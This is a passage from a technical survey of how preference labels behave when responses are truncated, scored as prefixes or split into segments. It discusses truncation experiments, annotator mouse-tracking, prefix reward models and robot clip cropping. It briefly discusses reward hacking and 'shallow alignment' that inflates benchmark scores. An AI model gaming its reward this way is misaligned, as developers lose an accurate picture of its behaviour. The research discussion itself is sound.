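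Quality is rarely spread evenly through a response, so this reasoning doesn't predict how truncation will affect a particular dataset. Cutting the ibuprofen responses to half their word count still leaves A's mention of blood pressure. Cutting them to a quarter leaves only A's opening hedge, which would probably lose to B's direct answer. Qi and colleagues illustrate their case for truncation with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Both of their sample responses answer in the first sentence and justify the answer afterward, so a cut does no harm. If the responses had compared the digits first and given the answer last, the same cut could have removed the answer from both.

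### Training on the first half

*Shallow Preference Signals* reports the main experiment on deliberate truncation. Qi and colleagues took three public preference datasets (Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow) and cut every response to 50, 40, 33 or 25 percent of its length. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google, and tested it on RewardBench. They later did the same with SHP, a dataset of responses by Reddit users with preferences based on Reddit votes.

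| Training data and RewardBench score (%) | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, total | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| Skywork, Chat only | 80.73 | 73.18 | 70.39 | 58.66 | 59.78 |
| Skywork, Reasoning only | 70.43 | 77.69 | 81.01 | 70.64 | 74.50 |
| UltraFeedback, total | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow, total | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
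| SHP, total | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Training on half of each response matched or nearly matched training on the full data on all four totals, and it did much better on RLHFlow. With less than 40 percent of each response, the totals fell on every dataset.

Skywork's total accuracy stayed steady while its Chat and Reasoning accuracy moved sharply in opposite directions. At 40 percent, Chat fell by 10 points and Reasoning rose by almost 11. At 25 percent, Chat was below 60 percent, where guessing scores 50. On RLHFlow, halving the responses raised Reasoning from 59.84 to 83.74 percent, lowered Chat by 2.5 points, and barely changed the other categories, so the whole improvement came from Reasoning. On UltraFeedback, halving the responses instead slightly raised Chat and slightly lowered Reasoning.

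A 24-point jump in Reasoning is hard to explain by noise removal alone. This category includes the math problems whose correct solutions always put the answer in a box. If truncation made a reward model favor the box more, or the rival heading less, its accuracy would rise even if it got no better at judging the mathematics. Qi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

No fixed weighting of the four category scores reproduces the published totals. When UltraFeedback responses were halved, three of the scores rose and Reasoning fell by 1.5 points, yet the total fell by 0.6, which requires Reasoning to carry more than two-thirds of the weight. On RLHFlow, Reasoning rose by 24 points and the total by only 6, which requires a weight of no more than a third. A plain average of the four Skywork scores falls slightly, from 75.9 with full responses to 75.7 at 50 percent and 75.2 at 40 percent,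 while the published total rises slightly. The tables also give a single figure for each condition, with no measure of how much repeated training runs would vary. Both the published totals and the plain average support the claim that half the text does about as well, but the half-point gain in the published total at 40 percent is too small to mean anything.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models separately on the four qualities that UltraFeedback rates, and tested them on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

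| Quality (test accuracy, %) | Full | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89 | 90 | 90 | 87 | 82 | 73 |
| Honesty | 87 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 79 | 76 |
| Instruction following | 91 | 91 | 86 | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Truthfulness | 85 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 81 | 64 |

At 20 percent of the original length, accuracy on instruction following dropped by 17 points, perhaps because many instructions concern the response as a whole, such as its length or the number of items in a list. Accuracy on truthfulness dropped by only 4 points at that length, then by another 17 at 10 percent. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test responses were also cut. If they were, the models had to identify the original winner from a fragment, so these figures measure predictive validity; otherwise, they measure how well training on fragments carries over to complete responses.

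For DPO, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. The model's length-corrected win rate was 21.45 percent before training and 24.90 percent after training on full responses. Training on responses cut to 50, 40, 33 and 25 percent of their length gave win rates of 25.19, 24.85, 23.51 and 21.13 percent, respectively. Without the length correction, the win rate was 23.92 percent for full responses and 24.15 percent for half-length ones.

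AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to distinguish the first three results. Preference training added only about 3.5 points in total. Keeping a quarter of the text seems to have eliminated that gain, since the resulting model did no better than one with no preference training.

Language models write from left to right, and each word depends on those before it, so an early advantage in machine-written text might last to the end because of how the text was produced. The test with SHP checked this possibility using responses written by people. The total SHP scores barely changed until the cuts became severe, which suggests that machine generation isn't the only reason early advantages persist. The stable scores are weaker evidence in Reasoning, where the model scored only 56.24 percent with full responses, so its score had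 little room to fall.

### What the scores leave open

Qi and colleagues conclude that the features separating good responses from bad ones are concentrated near the start of the response. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that the labels remained useful for training after moderate cuts. RewardBench uses complete responses, so a good score on it is evidence of training validity but not of judgment validity.

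A reward model can score well on RewardBench even when truncation flips many of its training labels. Suppose a cut reverses a quarter of the labels at random, as the calculation above would suggest for a cut at the halfway point. If people prefer one response 80 percent of the time, that response will be the recorded winner in $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=65$ percent of judgments. That is still a majority, so a reward model with enough data will rank it first. The gap between the two responses' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but RewardBench accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so accuracy could be the same with a flip rate of zero or 25 percent.

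Cutting each response to half its own length leaves the longer response longer. In the HH-RLHF sample, chosen responses averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130, which would become 71 and 65. A reward model that had learned to favor length could still use that cue. With a fixed limit of the kind TRL applies, the cue disappears if both responses exceed the limit, because they come out equally long. If only one exceeds it, that one loses its ending while the other stays complete. The results for proportional cuts are therefore weak evidence of what happens when software truncates at 1,024 tokens.

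The team also did not train on the *last* half of each response, so the results don't show whether the preference depends on the opening or on a quality present throughout. The difference affects what developers should keep. If the quality is present throughout, $\lambda$ is high, any half of the text would do, and the opening is a convenient sample of the response. If the opening decides the preference, the rest may be contributing little.

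Further experiments seem to favor the opening, but they don't settle the question. Qi and colleagues took a model trained with DPO on complete responses and measured, token by token, how far its predictions diverged from those of its reference model. The divergence was largest at the start and faded over the next few hundred tokens. They then generated the first part of each response with the DPO model and the rest with the reference model. For a given total divergence from the reference model, these hybrid responses earned more reward than responses generated from a blend of the two models' predictions. A second hybrid, which used the DPO model at any position where their predictions differed by more than a set amount and the reference model elsewhere, also did better than the blend.

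But these experiments measure where in the response DPO changed the model, which may not be where the original judges found the better response better. Once a response has begun as a refusal or a list, the two models may continue it in much the same way because both are given the same opening. In the limitations they added to the published version, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that DPO might have trouble learning preferences beyond the first tokens. If so, removing the later tokens does little harm to DPO because it was making poor use of them anyway, but the endings could still matter to readers.

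The test in which a DPO model ranked the truncated pairs is also weak evidence that the missing text was irrelevant to people. The model's agreement with the original labels rose with the amount of text, to about 75 percent for complete Skywork responses but only about 65 percent for complete SHP responses. Since the model made this many errors with the full text, its agreement may have dropped only slightly after truncation because it never used the late content. A larger model that can detect an error in the final paragraph would lose more accuracy from truncation, but the experiments used only models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

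Qi and colleagues present truncation as a way to limit *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But they also call training on truncated data "shallow alignment" and warn that it may improve benchmark results while moving models further from human values. They recommend methods that use the whole response. The two positions are compatible if the benchmarks reward a good opening more than users do. A model trained only on openings gets no direct credit for careful advice in its last paragraph, and a benchmark whose scores rarely depend on last paragraphs won't show if that advice gets worse.

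### How far annotators read

Labels may stay valid after truncation simply because the annotators never read the endings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* describes an experiment in which 300 people recruited online each compared ten pairs of responses, with three people judging each of the 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The software recorded how long the pointer stayed on each word and ignored stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, assuming the participant hadn't read the word.

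Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response, but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in responses they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose. The researchers think people often recognize the weaker response early and see no need to finish it.

If the original annotators read mainly the openings of the two complete responses, a new judge who sees only those openings would be working from much the same text and would often reach the same verdict. A low flip rate would then show that truncation had preserved the annotators' judgment, but that judgment might never have taken account of a serious error, or an excellent piece of advice, near the end.

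People, however, can stop early when one response is plainly worse and read on when the two are close. A length limit cuts both kinds of pair at the same point, and the labels on close pairs are the most likely to flip. The mouse movements show some of this flexibility. In 54 percent of trials, participants returned to a section they had already left, and they returned to the response they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38.4 percent of trials against 25.4).

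Reading more of the text didn't noticeably improve agreement. Pairs of annotators who agreed had covered 58 percent of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57 percent. These figures understate how much people read, because the pointer passes quickly over words such as "a" and "the". The similarity could mean that the endings seldom mattered, but the judgments were also noisy. Participants matched the original label only 59 percent of the time, so even a strong effect of reading to the end might have been hard to detect.

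The method may have encouraged skipping. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, which several people in a pilot study complained about, and participants received a flat fee of $3. On the other hand, the responses averaged fewer than 150 words, and annotators may skip a larger share of a thousand-word response. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of both responses, which would at least make new labels depend on the endings.

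Human raters stopping partway through a response can't explain the UltraFeedback results, because the ratings came from GPT-4, which received each response in full. An AI judge may still give extra weight to the opening, but a more likely reason that half the text was enough is a quality that runs through the whole response.

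## Preference labels on unfinished responses as forecasts

Some systems have to score a response while a model is still writing it. In *guided decoding*, a language model generates several possible continuations, a reward model scores each one together with the text so far, and the system keeps the best. This steers the output without retraining the language model. In *early stopping*, the system starts many responses to one prompt and abandons those that score poorly partway through, as *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) proposes. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies early stopping partway through individual steps of mathematical solutions and reports that scoring after 32 to 64 tokens saves 60 to 85 percent of the later scoring calls and computation. Reinforcement learning often needs partial scores too. PPO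 (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, uses a *value model* to estimate at every token how well the response will turn out.

Preference datasets compare only complete responses, so developers need another way to evaluate unfinished ones. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests asking an AI judge about the prefix in some settings, and in others scoring it with a reward model trained on complete responses. Developers can also truncate the responses in each pair, keep the original labels, and train a reward model on the prefixes. Whether that makes sense depends on what a label on a prefix means.

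### Standalone judgments and forecasts

A *standalone judgment* compares two unfinished responses without considering how they would have continued. A *forecast* uses them to predict which full response people would prefer.

If we cut the ibuprofen responses after their first sentences, someone judging only those sentences would probably prefer B's direct opening to A's hedge, so the inherited label, which favors A, is a flip. The same label can't be flipped when it is used as evidence for a forecast, because it then records which full response won in one comparison that began this way. If hedged openings like A's win 70 percent of such comparisons, 30 percent of the inherited labels will favor the direct opening, and a model trained on all of them should learn to give the hedged opening a 70 percent chance of winning.

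A system choosing which draft to continue needs a forecast of which finished response will be better, since the user will see only the finished text. But if a length limit will end the response at the cut, the user gets the fragment, so the relevant judgment is of the fragment on its own.

### Scoring prefixes with an ordinary reward model

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give prefixes arbitrary scores. They treat a response's score as the sum of a reward for each token. Training constrains only this sum, and many different sequences of token rewards add up to the same total, so the sum over a prefix can be anything.

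Their example is a model that gives zero reward to every token except the last, which receives the entire score. This model can rank complete responses perfectly, but in guided decoding it gives every continuation the same score until the last token, so the language model writes almost the whole response without guidance.

The theorem describes what the training loss permits, and a real network may do better. A network that has learned to score complete responses will usually give related scores to similar fragments. "Yes, you can take them together" could also be a complete answer, and a reward model trained on many short answers might score it as one. Its score would then be closer to a standalone judgment than to a forecast. The score can also depend on where the response is cut. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) warns that a cut in the middle of a word can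 lower the score of an otherwise better fragment because the text is malformed.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found an encouraging correlation between partial and final scores on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, rising from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. Part of that rise is inevitable, because the partial text increasingly overlaps with the full text. If the correlation was computed across prompts, it may also reflect that some prompts get higher scores than others, which doesn't help a system choose between two responses to the same prompt.

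Rashid and colleagues tested that choice on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25 percent of their length, a quarter to 50 percent and a quarter to 75 percent, and left the rest whole. Two people then chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising for completion, which is a forecast. With ties removed, an ordinary reward model agreed with these choices 50, 43 and 50 percent of the time on the fragments, and 80 percent on the complete summaries. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

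### Giving every prefix the full label

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. For each length $i$, they use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R^{\,i}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w^{1:i})-r_\phi(x,y_l^{1:i})\big)\Big]$$

where $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of a response. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with prefixes in place of full responses, so every prefix inherits the full label. The researchers acknowledge that people would find such fragments hard to compare. They justify the label by treating the chosen prefix as the beginning of a response that won.

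A lemma makes this precise. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training produces scores that satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,p_1)-r_\phi(x,p_2)\big) = P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,\ y_1 \text{ begins with } p_1,\ y_2 \text{ begins with } p_2\big)$$

Suppose the response starting with $p_1$ wins a share $q$ of all comparisons that begin with a particular pair of prefixes. If the model gives $p_1$ a probability $s$ of winning, its average loss is $-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$, which is smallest when $s=q$. The model therefore learns how often responses with these prefixes win. The loss doesn't depend on which prefix people would prefer on its own.

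The lemma assumes that one score per prefix can reproduce all of these probabilities, which isn't always possible. Suppose a dull prefix always leads to a finished response that scores 0, a solid one always leads to a score of 1, and a risky one leads to 10 or −10 with equal probability. The solid prefix beats the dull one 73 percent of the time, while the risky prefix wins about half the time against either. To match the risky prefix's results, all three would need roughly equal scores, but then the solid prefix would be predicted to beat the dull one only about half the time. In practice the scores can only approximate the true probabilities.

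The same three openings show that "forecast" can mean several things. By average final score, the solid opening is the best and the other two tie. Standard RLHF would instead favor the risky one, because its exact solution multiplies the probability of each full response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weight on an opening is therefore the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its possible endings. With $\beta=1$, that is 1 for the dull opening, 2.7 for the solid one and about 11,000 for the risky one. Computing this average for real text would require summing over every possible continuation. Rashid and colleagues avoid the sum, and they prove that, as a result, their method doesn't match any single RLHF policy.

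To test the method, they used the prefix scores to guide GPT2-large, an older and fairly small language model, in summarizing Reddit posts. A separate reward model scored the finished summaries at 2.36 on average, against 1.57 for ARGS, an earlier method that scores prefixes with an ordinary reward model. Some of that lead came from sampling tokens. When the new method always took the highest-scoring token, as ARGS does, its average was 2.06. On HH-RLHF dialogue the two methods scored −0.88 and −0.97, a difference well within the sampling error. These results concern training validity, and they suggest that inherited labels on prefixes can help with some tasks.

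### The forecast depends on who writes the rest

A forecast from a prefix needs an assumption about the continuation. For a prefix $p$ and a language model $\pi$ that will finish the response, the expected final score is

$$V_\pi(x,p)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,p)}\big[r(x,p\oplus c)\big]$$

where $c$ is the continuation and $p\oplus c$ the complete response. Changing $\pi$ can change the value of the same prefix.

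For example, suppose a careful medical assistant follows "I'm not sure there's a simple answer to that" with a correct warning nine times in ten, while a weaker chatbot does so three times in ten and otherwise rambles. If the warning always beats response B and rambling always loses, the opening has a 90 percent chance of winning with the first system and a 30 percent chance with the second. A standalone judgment of the opening is the same in both cases because the text is the same.

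Researchers can measure this dependence in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, estimated how much a partial solution raises that probability. They had each of six small language models complete each partial solution eight times, and compared the model's success rate with its rate when starting from scratch.

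On average, prefixes affected the six models in similar ways. Longer prefixes of correct solutions helped more, while short prefixes of wrong solutions made little difference and longer ones did increasing harm. The effects of individual prefixes varied more between models, especially when the models' abilities differed widely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a hint may help a weak model but add little for a strong one, while a compressed argument that skips steps may help only the strong one.

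They then trained a reward model on 280,000 comparisons of prefixes, using the measured improvement to decide which prefix was better. These labels are also forecasts, but they aren't inherited from the original solutions, whose correctness affected only which pairs the researchers sampled. The method takes a lot of compute, with 48 completions per prefix plus the attempts from scratch, and it works only when a program can check the answers. No program can check advice about ibuprofen, which is one reason chatbot developers use inherited labels instead.

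An inherited label reflects a single continuation, written by whichever model or person produced the original response. Developers who use the prefix scores to guide another model assume that it would finish those prefixes similarly.

### What AI judges prefer in the fragments

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested inherited labels against standalone judgments. They start from *score consistency*. A reward model has this property if, whenever one full response scores at least as high as another, each prefix of the first also scores at least as high as the same-length prefix of the second. They argue that guided decoding with such a model would reach the highest-scoring response.

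Taken literally, the definition of score consistency is too strict to be useful. Either ibuprofen opening could begin an excellent answer or a terrible one. An excellent answer with the hedged opening beats a terrible one with the direct opening, so the definition requires the hedged opening to score at least as high as the direct one. If the endings are swapped, the direct opening must score at least as high as the hedged one, so the two must score the same. This applies to any two openings that could each lead to the better response, and guided decoding can't use tied scores to choose between them. Score consistency can therefore hold only as a tendency in a particular dataset.

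Xie and colleagues measured this tendency on HH-RLHF. Ordinary reward models scored the chosen response's prefix higher in 57 percent of pairs at 5 tokens and 60 percent at 50 tokens. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, picked that prefix in fewer than 45 percent of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65 percent at 50. In their published judging instructions, Xie and colleagues warned that the answers might be incomplete and asked for the better of the two as they stood.

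Ties could push agreement below 50 percent even if the judges didn't prefer the openings of the losing responses. The published formula counts a case as agreement only if the chosen prefix scores strictly higher, so every tie counts as disagreement. The instructions allow a tie only when the two answers are the same, which must happen fairly often when the prefixes are only 5 tokens long. If 10 percent of pairs were ties and the judges picked at random in the rest, agreement would be 45 percent. Keeping replies without a usable verdict in the total would also lower the figure, but Xie and colleagues don't explain how they treated those replies.

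The estimated flip rate at 50 tokens depends on how often the AI judges contradict the labels on complete responses. Suppose they agreed with 65 percent of the labels at 50 tokens, with no ties. If they also contradict 35 percent of the labels on complete HH-RLHF responses, the formula for correcting flip rates gives zero. If they contradict 25 percent, it gives 20 percent. Human participants in the studies described earlier contradicted 41 to 44 percent of HH-RLHF labels on complete responses, so a high rate is plausible for AI judges too. These results are therefore weak evidence that cutting at 50 tokens flips many labels.

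Xie and colleagues nonetheless took the disagreement as a reason not to trust every inherited label. Their method, SP-PRM, cuts each pair at several random points and has a larger reward model score the resulting prefixes. It discards a pair if the larger model contradicts the inherited label. Otherwise it weights the pair by $1/H$, where

$$H=-\big[q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q)\big],\qquad q=\sigma(|\Delta|)$$

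and $\Delta$ is the gap between the larger model's two scores. $H$ is an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so confident verdicts get more weight. A pair with a gap of 3 counts for about 3.6 times as much as a pair with almost no gap, and a pair with a gap of 5 counts for about 17 times as much.

The filter relies on a reward model trained on complete responses, and such models may give prefixes arbitrary scores. Xie and colleagues defend the choice by reporting that these models agreed with the AI judges more than 65 percent of the time at every prefix length they tested. The surviving labels are part forecast and part standalone judgment, because they mark cases where the eventual winner also had the opening that the larger model preferred.

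The filter seems to matter a lot. Xie and colleagues tried six ways of using a reward model to choose text on HH-RLHF, each with two language models, and had GPT-4 compare the results with unguided responses. SP-PRM had a higher rate of wins and ties than the ordinary reward model in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Without the filter and weights, every prefix inherited its full response's label, and the rate was lower than the ordinary reward model's in 11 of 12.

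| Share of wins and ties against unguided responses (%) | Ordinary reward model | Inherited labels, no filter | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token (ARGS), 3B model | 56.3 | 46.0 | 57.0 |
| Token by token (ARGS), 8B model | 52.7 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| In passages of 30 tokens, 3B model | 68.0 | 64.7 | 74.3 |
| In passages of 30 tokens, 8B model | 66.0 | 62.0 | 70.3 |

In a sample answer about scrambled eggs, the model trained without the filter steered the text to "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." The 12 comparisons aren't independent because they share a test set, but the pattern is consistent. Rashid and colleagues, however, used unfiltered inherited labels and matched or beat the ordinary reward model. The two teams used different models and mostly different search methods, and neither study shows which difference was responsible.

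Guidance based on poor scores for partial responses can be worse than no guidance. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 54 percent without guidance and 45.5 percent when an ordinary reward model guided it token by token. SP-PRM raised that to 52.5 percent, slightly below the unguided model.

### Training partial scores to predict the final score

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, obtains forecasts without labeling prefixes at all. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps the ordinary loss on complete pairs and adds two terms for each response. Writing $r_k$ for the model's output after token $k$ and $r_K$ for its final output, the terms are

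$$L_{\text{lookahead}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k-\bar r_K\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-\bar r_k\big)^2$$

The bar marks a number that the training step treats as fixed. The lookahead term pulls every intermediate score toward the final one, and the smoothness term pulls it toward the score at the next token. If these targets were not fixed, the model could reduce the penalty by moving its final score toward its early guesses, which would make its rankings of complete responses worse.

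Because these penalties use squared error, minimizing them makes the score of an unfinished response a forecast of its final score. If responses with the same opening end with a score of 4 half the time and 0 the other half, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 2, their mean. A score can also predict the score one token later, and so predict the final score indirectly. Value models in reinforcement learning use the same two kinds of target.

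Nikulkov trained models on Skywork and tested whether they could pick the preferred response when given only the first half of each. The comparison included a DPO-style model, whose score is a sum over tokens and is therefore defined at every token.

| Accuracy on Skywork (%) | Standard, half | DPO-style, half | TCRM, half | TCRM, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 63.5 | 84.2 |
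| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 84.7 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | 88.9 | 93.6 |

From half a response, the standard models did little better than guessing, even though the 32B version reached 93.5 percent on full responses. This supports Rashid and colleagues' warning, but the test is harsh because it reads the model's output at a position not used in training. The DPO-style models did much better from half a response, which helps explain why Qi and colleagues' DPO model could still rank truncated pairs. But they were less accurate on full responses, where the 32B version reached 82.6 percent.

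Nikulkov found that TCRM's high intermediate scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores, which suggests that its forecasts were too cautious. Intermediate scores also started too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, but that alone isn't a fault, since even an ideal forecaster would underestimate the eventual winners. The forecasts were still useful in reinforcement learning. When a single frozen TCRM served as both reward model and value model in PPO, peak memory use fell by 27 percent and each training step took 19 percent less time. Scores from a separate reward model were similar.

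Nikulkov also cautions that an intermediate score is an expected outcome and doesn't measure the intrinsic quality of the prefix. A high score on a hedged opening would mean that good answers in the training data often begin that way.

### Reconciling 89 percent with 45 percent

TCRM's 88.9 percent and the AI judges' figure of less than 45 percent both measure agreement with inherited labels, but they come from very different tests.

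| Data and text shown | Who decides | Question | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 5 tokens | GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | Which fragment is better? | Under 45% |
| HH-RLHF, 50 tokens | GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | Which fragment is better? | Under 65% |
| HH-RLHF, first half | TCRM trained on HH-RLHF | Which full response won? | 66.1% |
| Skywork, first half | TCRM trained on Skywork (32B) | Which full response won? | 88.9% |

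The dataset accounts for much of the gap. On HH-RLHF, TCRM reached only 72.5 percent with full responses, so its forecasts from half of each response had little room to do better than 66.1 percent, which is close to the upper bound on the judges' agreement at 50 tokens. Length also matters, because HH-RLHF responses average roughly 180 tokens, judging by the mouse-tracking study's sample. At that length, 50 tokens is a little over a quarter of a typical response, and 5 tokens is often less than a sentence.

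The forecasters also had an advantage over the judges. TCRM was trained on thousands of labels from the same dataset, so it could use any feature of an opening that tends to go with winning, including the style of a stronger model. Its 88.9 percent exceeds the 75 percent expected from half a response if the opening is unrelated to the rest, so the first halves of Skywork responses clearly contain information about which response won. That information could be a habit of phrasing that doesn't make the first half any better to read.

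The remaining difference may come from the question judges were asked, but these studies can't isolate its effect. A direct test would give judges from the same pool the same prefixes, then ask some which fragment is better and others which full response would probably win. On the ibuprofen pair, the two groups' answers should differ after one sentence and agree after two, because by then A has named the risk.

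## Splitting responses into segments

Developers who split responses into segments can copy the whole pair's label to every segment, learn segment scores that together account for the label, or ask for new judgments of the segments.

### A winning response with losing parts

Suppose two answers to a programming question, A and B, each contain code, an explanation and a suggested test. A's code works but B's doesn't, which puts A ahead by 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale. B leads by 1 for its clearer explanation and by 0.5 for its slightly better test. If these differences are additive, A leads by $3-1-0.5=1.5$ overall and wins 82 percent of comparisons. If a label favoring A is copied to each part, it will be wrong for the explanation and the test.

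| Part | A's lead | Chance that a new judge picks A | Inherited label | Size of training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +3 | 95% | Right | 0.05 |
| Explanation | −1 | 27% | Wrong | 0.73 |
| Test | −0.5 | 38% | Wrong | 0.62 |
| Whole answer | +1.5 | 82% | Right | 0.18 |

The last column shows how hard each label would push a reward model that already had the right scores. For a lead of $d$, the push is $1-\sigma(d)$. The two wrong labels account for 97 percent of the total push on the three parts, so training on all three labels would mostly undo the correct scores.

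This pair is worse than average. If the three parts were equally variable and unrelated in quality, the arcsine formula for truncated responses would put the share of wrong labels at 30 percent.

### Cropping clips of robot movement

Copied labels have worked fairly well for simulated robots. A judge compares two short clips of a robot moving, and a reward model learns to predict a reward for each step of a clip. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, introduced *temporal cropping* to get more out of each comparison. For a labeled pair of 60-step clips, the algorithm has four steps:

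1. Choose a random length between 45 and 55 steps.
2. Choose a random starting point in each clip, separately, that leaves room for a crop of that length.
3. Cut out the two crops.
4. Train the reward model on the crops with the original label.

Both crops have the same length because the reward model scores a clip by adding up the scores of its steps, so a longer crop could score higher just because it is longer. Park and colleagues justify copying the label with the intuition that slightly shifting or resizing two clips probably wouldn't change which one a person prefers.

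The SURF paper tested cropping by adding it to PEBBLE, an existing method for training robots from preferences. With only 100 labels, cropping improved a simulated walker's performance. It also helped when combined with SURF's other component, in which the reward model labels new pairs whenever it is confident. Tests on two robot-arm tasks, opening a window and using a hammer, gave similar results. The range of crop lengths made little difference, although the widest range did slightly worse than the next widest.

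The judge in these experiments was a program that labeled the clip with the higher true reward as preferred. It could have relabeled every crop without human effort, giving the exact rate at which cropping flips the preference. Park and colleagues instead kept the original labels for the crops and measured how well the robots performed, which is evidence of training validity only.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cut 20 pairs of crops, each 35 to 45 steps long, from every labeled pair of 50-step clips. These add much less information than 20 new labels would, because any two crops of the same clip share at least 20 steps, and if the original label is wrong, all 20 pairs repeat the mistake. They found that the crops helped on most tasks but not all, and that taking 100 crops per pair was not reliably better than 20.

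They also reran SURF using its published code. It outperformed PEBBLE in nine of 15 combinations of task and number of labels, but did worse in the other six, including all three robot-arm tasks. In a door-opening task, for example, SURF succeeded 50 percent of the time and PEBBLE 80 percent. Scores varied widely between runs, and the labels that SURF generates for itself may have caused the failures, so these results aren't clear evidence against cropping. Still, the improvements in the original experiments may not carry over to other tasks.

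### Why text is harder to crop

SURF's crops keep at least three-quarters of each clip. By the arcsine formula, keeping 50 of 60 steps would flip only 13 percent of labels even if the steps were unrelated. The flip rate should be lower in practice, because a robot that is walking well at one step is usually walking well at the next.

A clip of movement is also easier to divide. It is already an arbitrary excerpt from a longer stretch of behavior, so cropping it doesn't remove an introduction or conclusion. In most of these experiments, each step's record included the robot's position and movement, so a reward model could assess the step without information from earlier ones. The scripted judge added up the rewards for individual steps, so the quality of a cropped clip was exactly the total reward for the steps it contained.

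Text has few of these advantages. A sentence such as "This is safe at low doses" means little without the sentence that names the drug, and removing a single "not" can reverse a recommendation. Choosing each crop's starting point separately is also a problem, because one crop might begin with an answer and the other with a caveat. Sentence-sized pieces are also far shorter, relative to the whole, than SURF's crops.

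Even for robots, the argument is weaker when people are the judges. Hu and colleagues describe two clips of a robot meant to run. In the first it stands still, and in the second it lies down but moves forward slightly. Their scripted judge preferred the second clip because it rewarded only speed, but they expected people to reject it. Someone who cares about posture might reject a whole clip because the robot falls over in the last five steps, and cropping out the fall could then flip the label. Hu and colleagues trained one robot on 100 human labels and got better results than with PEBBLE, but the people judged the original clips, and the method included other changes besides cropping.

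### Learning segment scores from the label on the whole

Developers can avoid copying the label by treating it as evidence about a combination of segment scores. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) begin by splitting each response where its continuation is hard to predict. Before each token, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If the entropy (uncertainty) of that distribution exceeds 1.75, the token starts a new segment. The idea is that the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its first word. They estimate that this cutoff and slightly higher ones give segments of about three to seven words.

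A reward model then scores each segment, given the prompt and the segments before it. The score of the response is the average:

$$e_\phi(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\phi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})$$

Here $a_t$ is segment $t$, $a_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response, and $T$ is the number of segments. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with $e_\phi(x,y_w)-e_\phi(x,y_l)$ as the difference in scores, so the label still applies only to the complete responses. In the programming example, the model could learn to score B's explanation higher while still scoring A higher overall.

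Yin and colleagues chose to average the segment scores after looking at examples from their training data, and they say other datasets may need a different rule. Averaging the scores instead of adding them can change which response ranks higher. Two segments that score 3 and 1 have a higher average than three segments that each score 1.5, but a lower total. Neither rule suits a mathematical proof in which one false step makes the whole proof invalid.

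The team then trained language models with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Typical segment scores vary with position, so they normalized each score using the estimated mean and spread at its relative position. They also divided each segment's score evenly among its tokens. The table gives the results for Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on three sets of instructions with GPT-4o as the judge.

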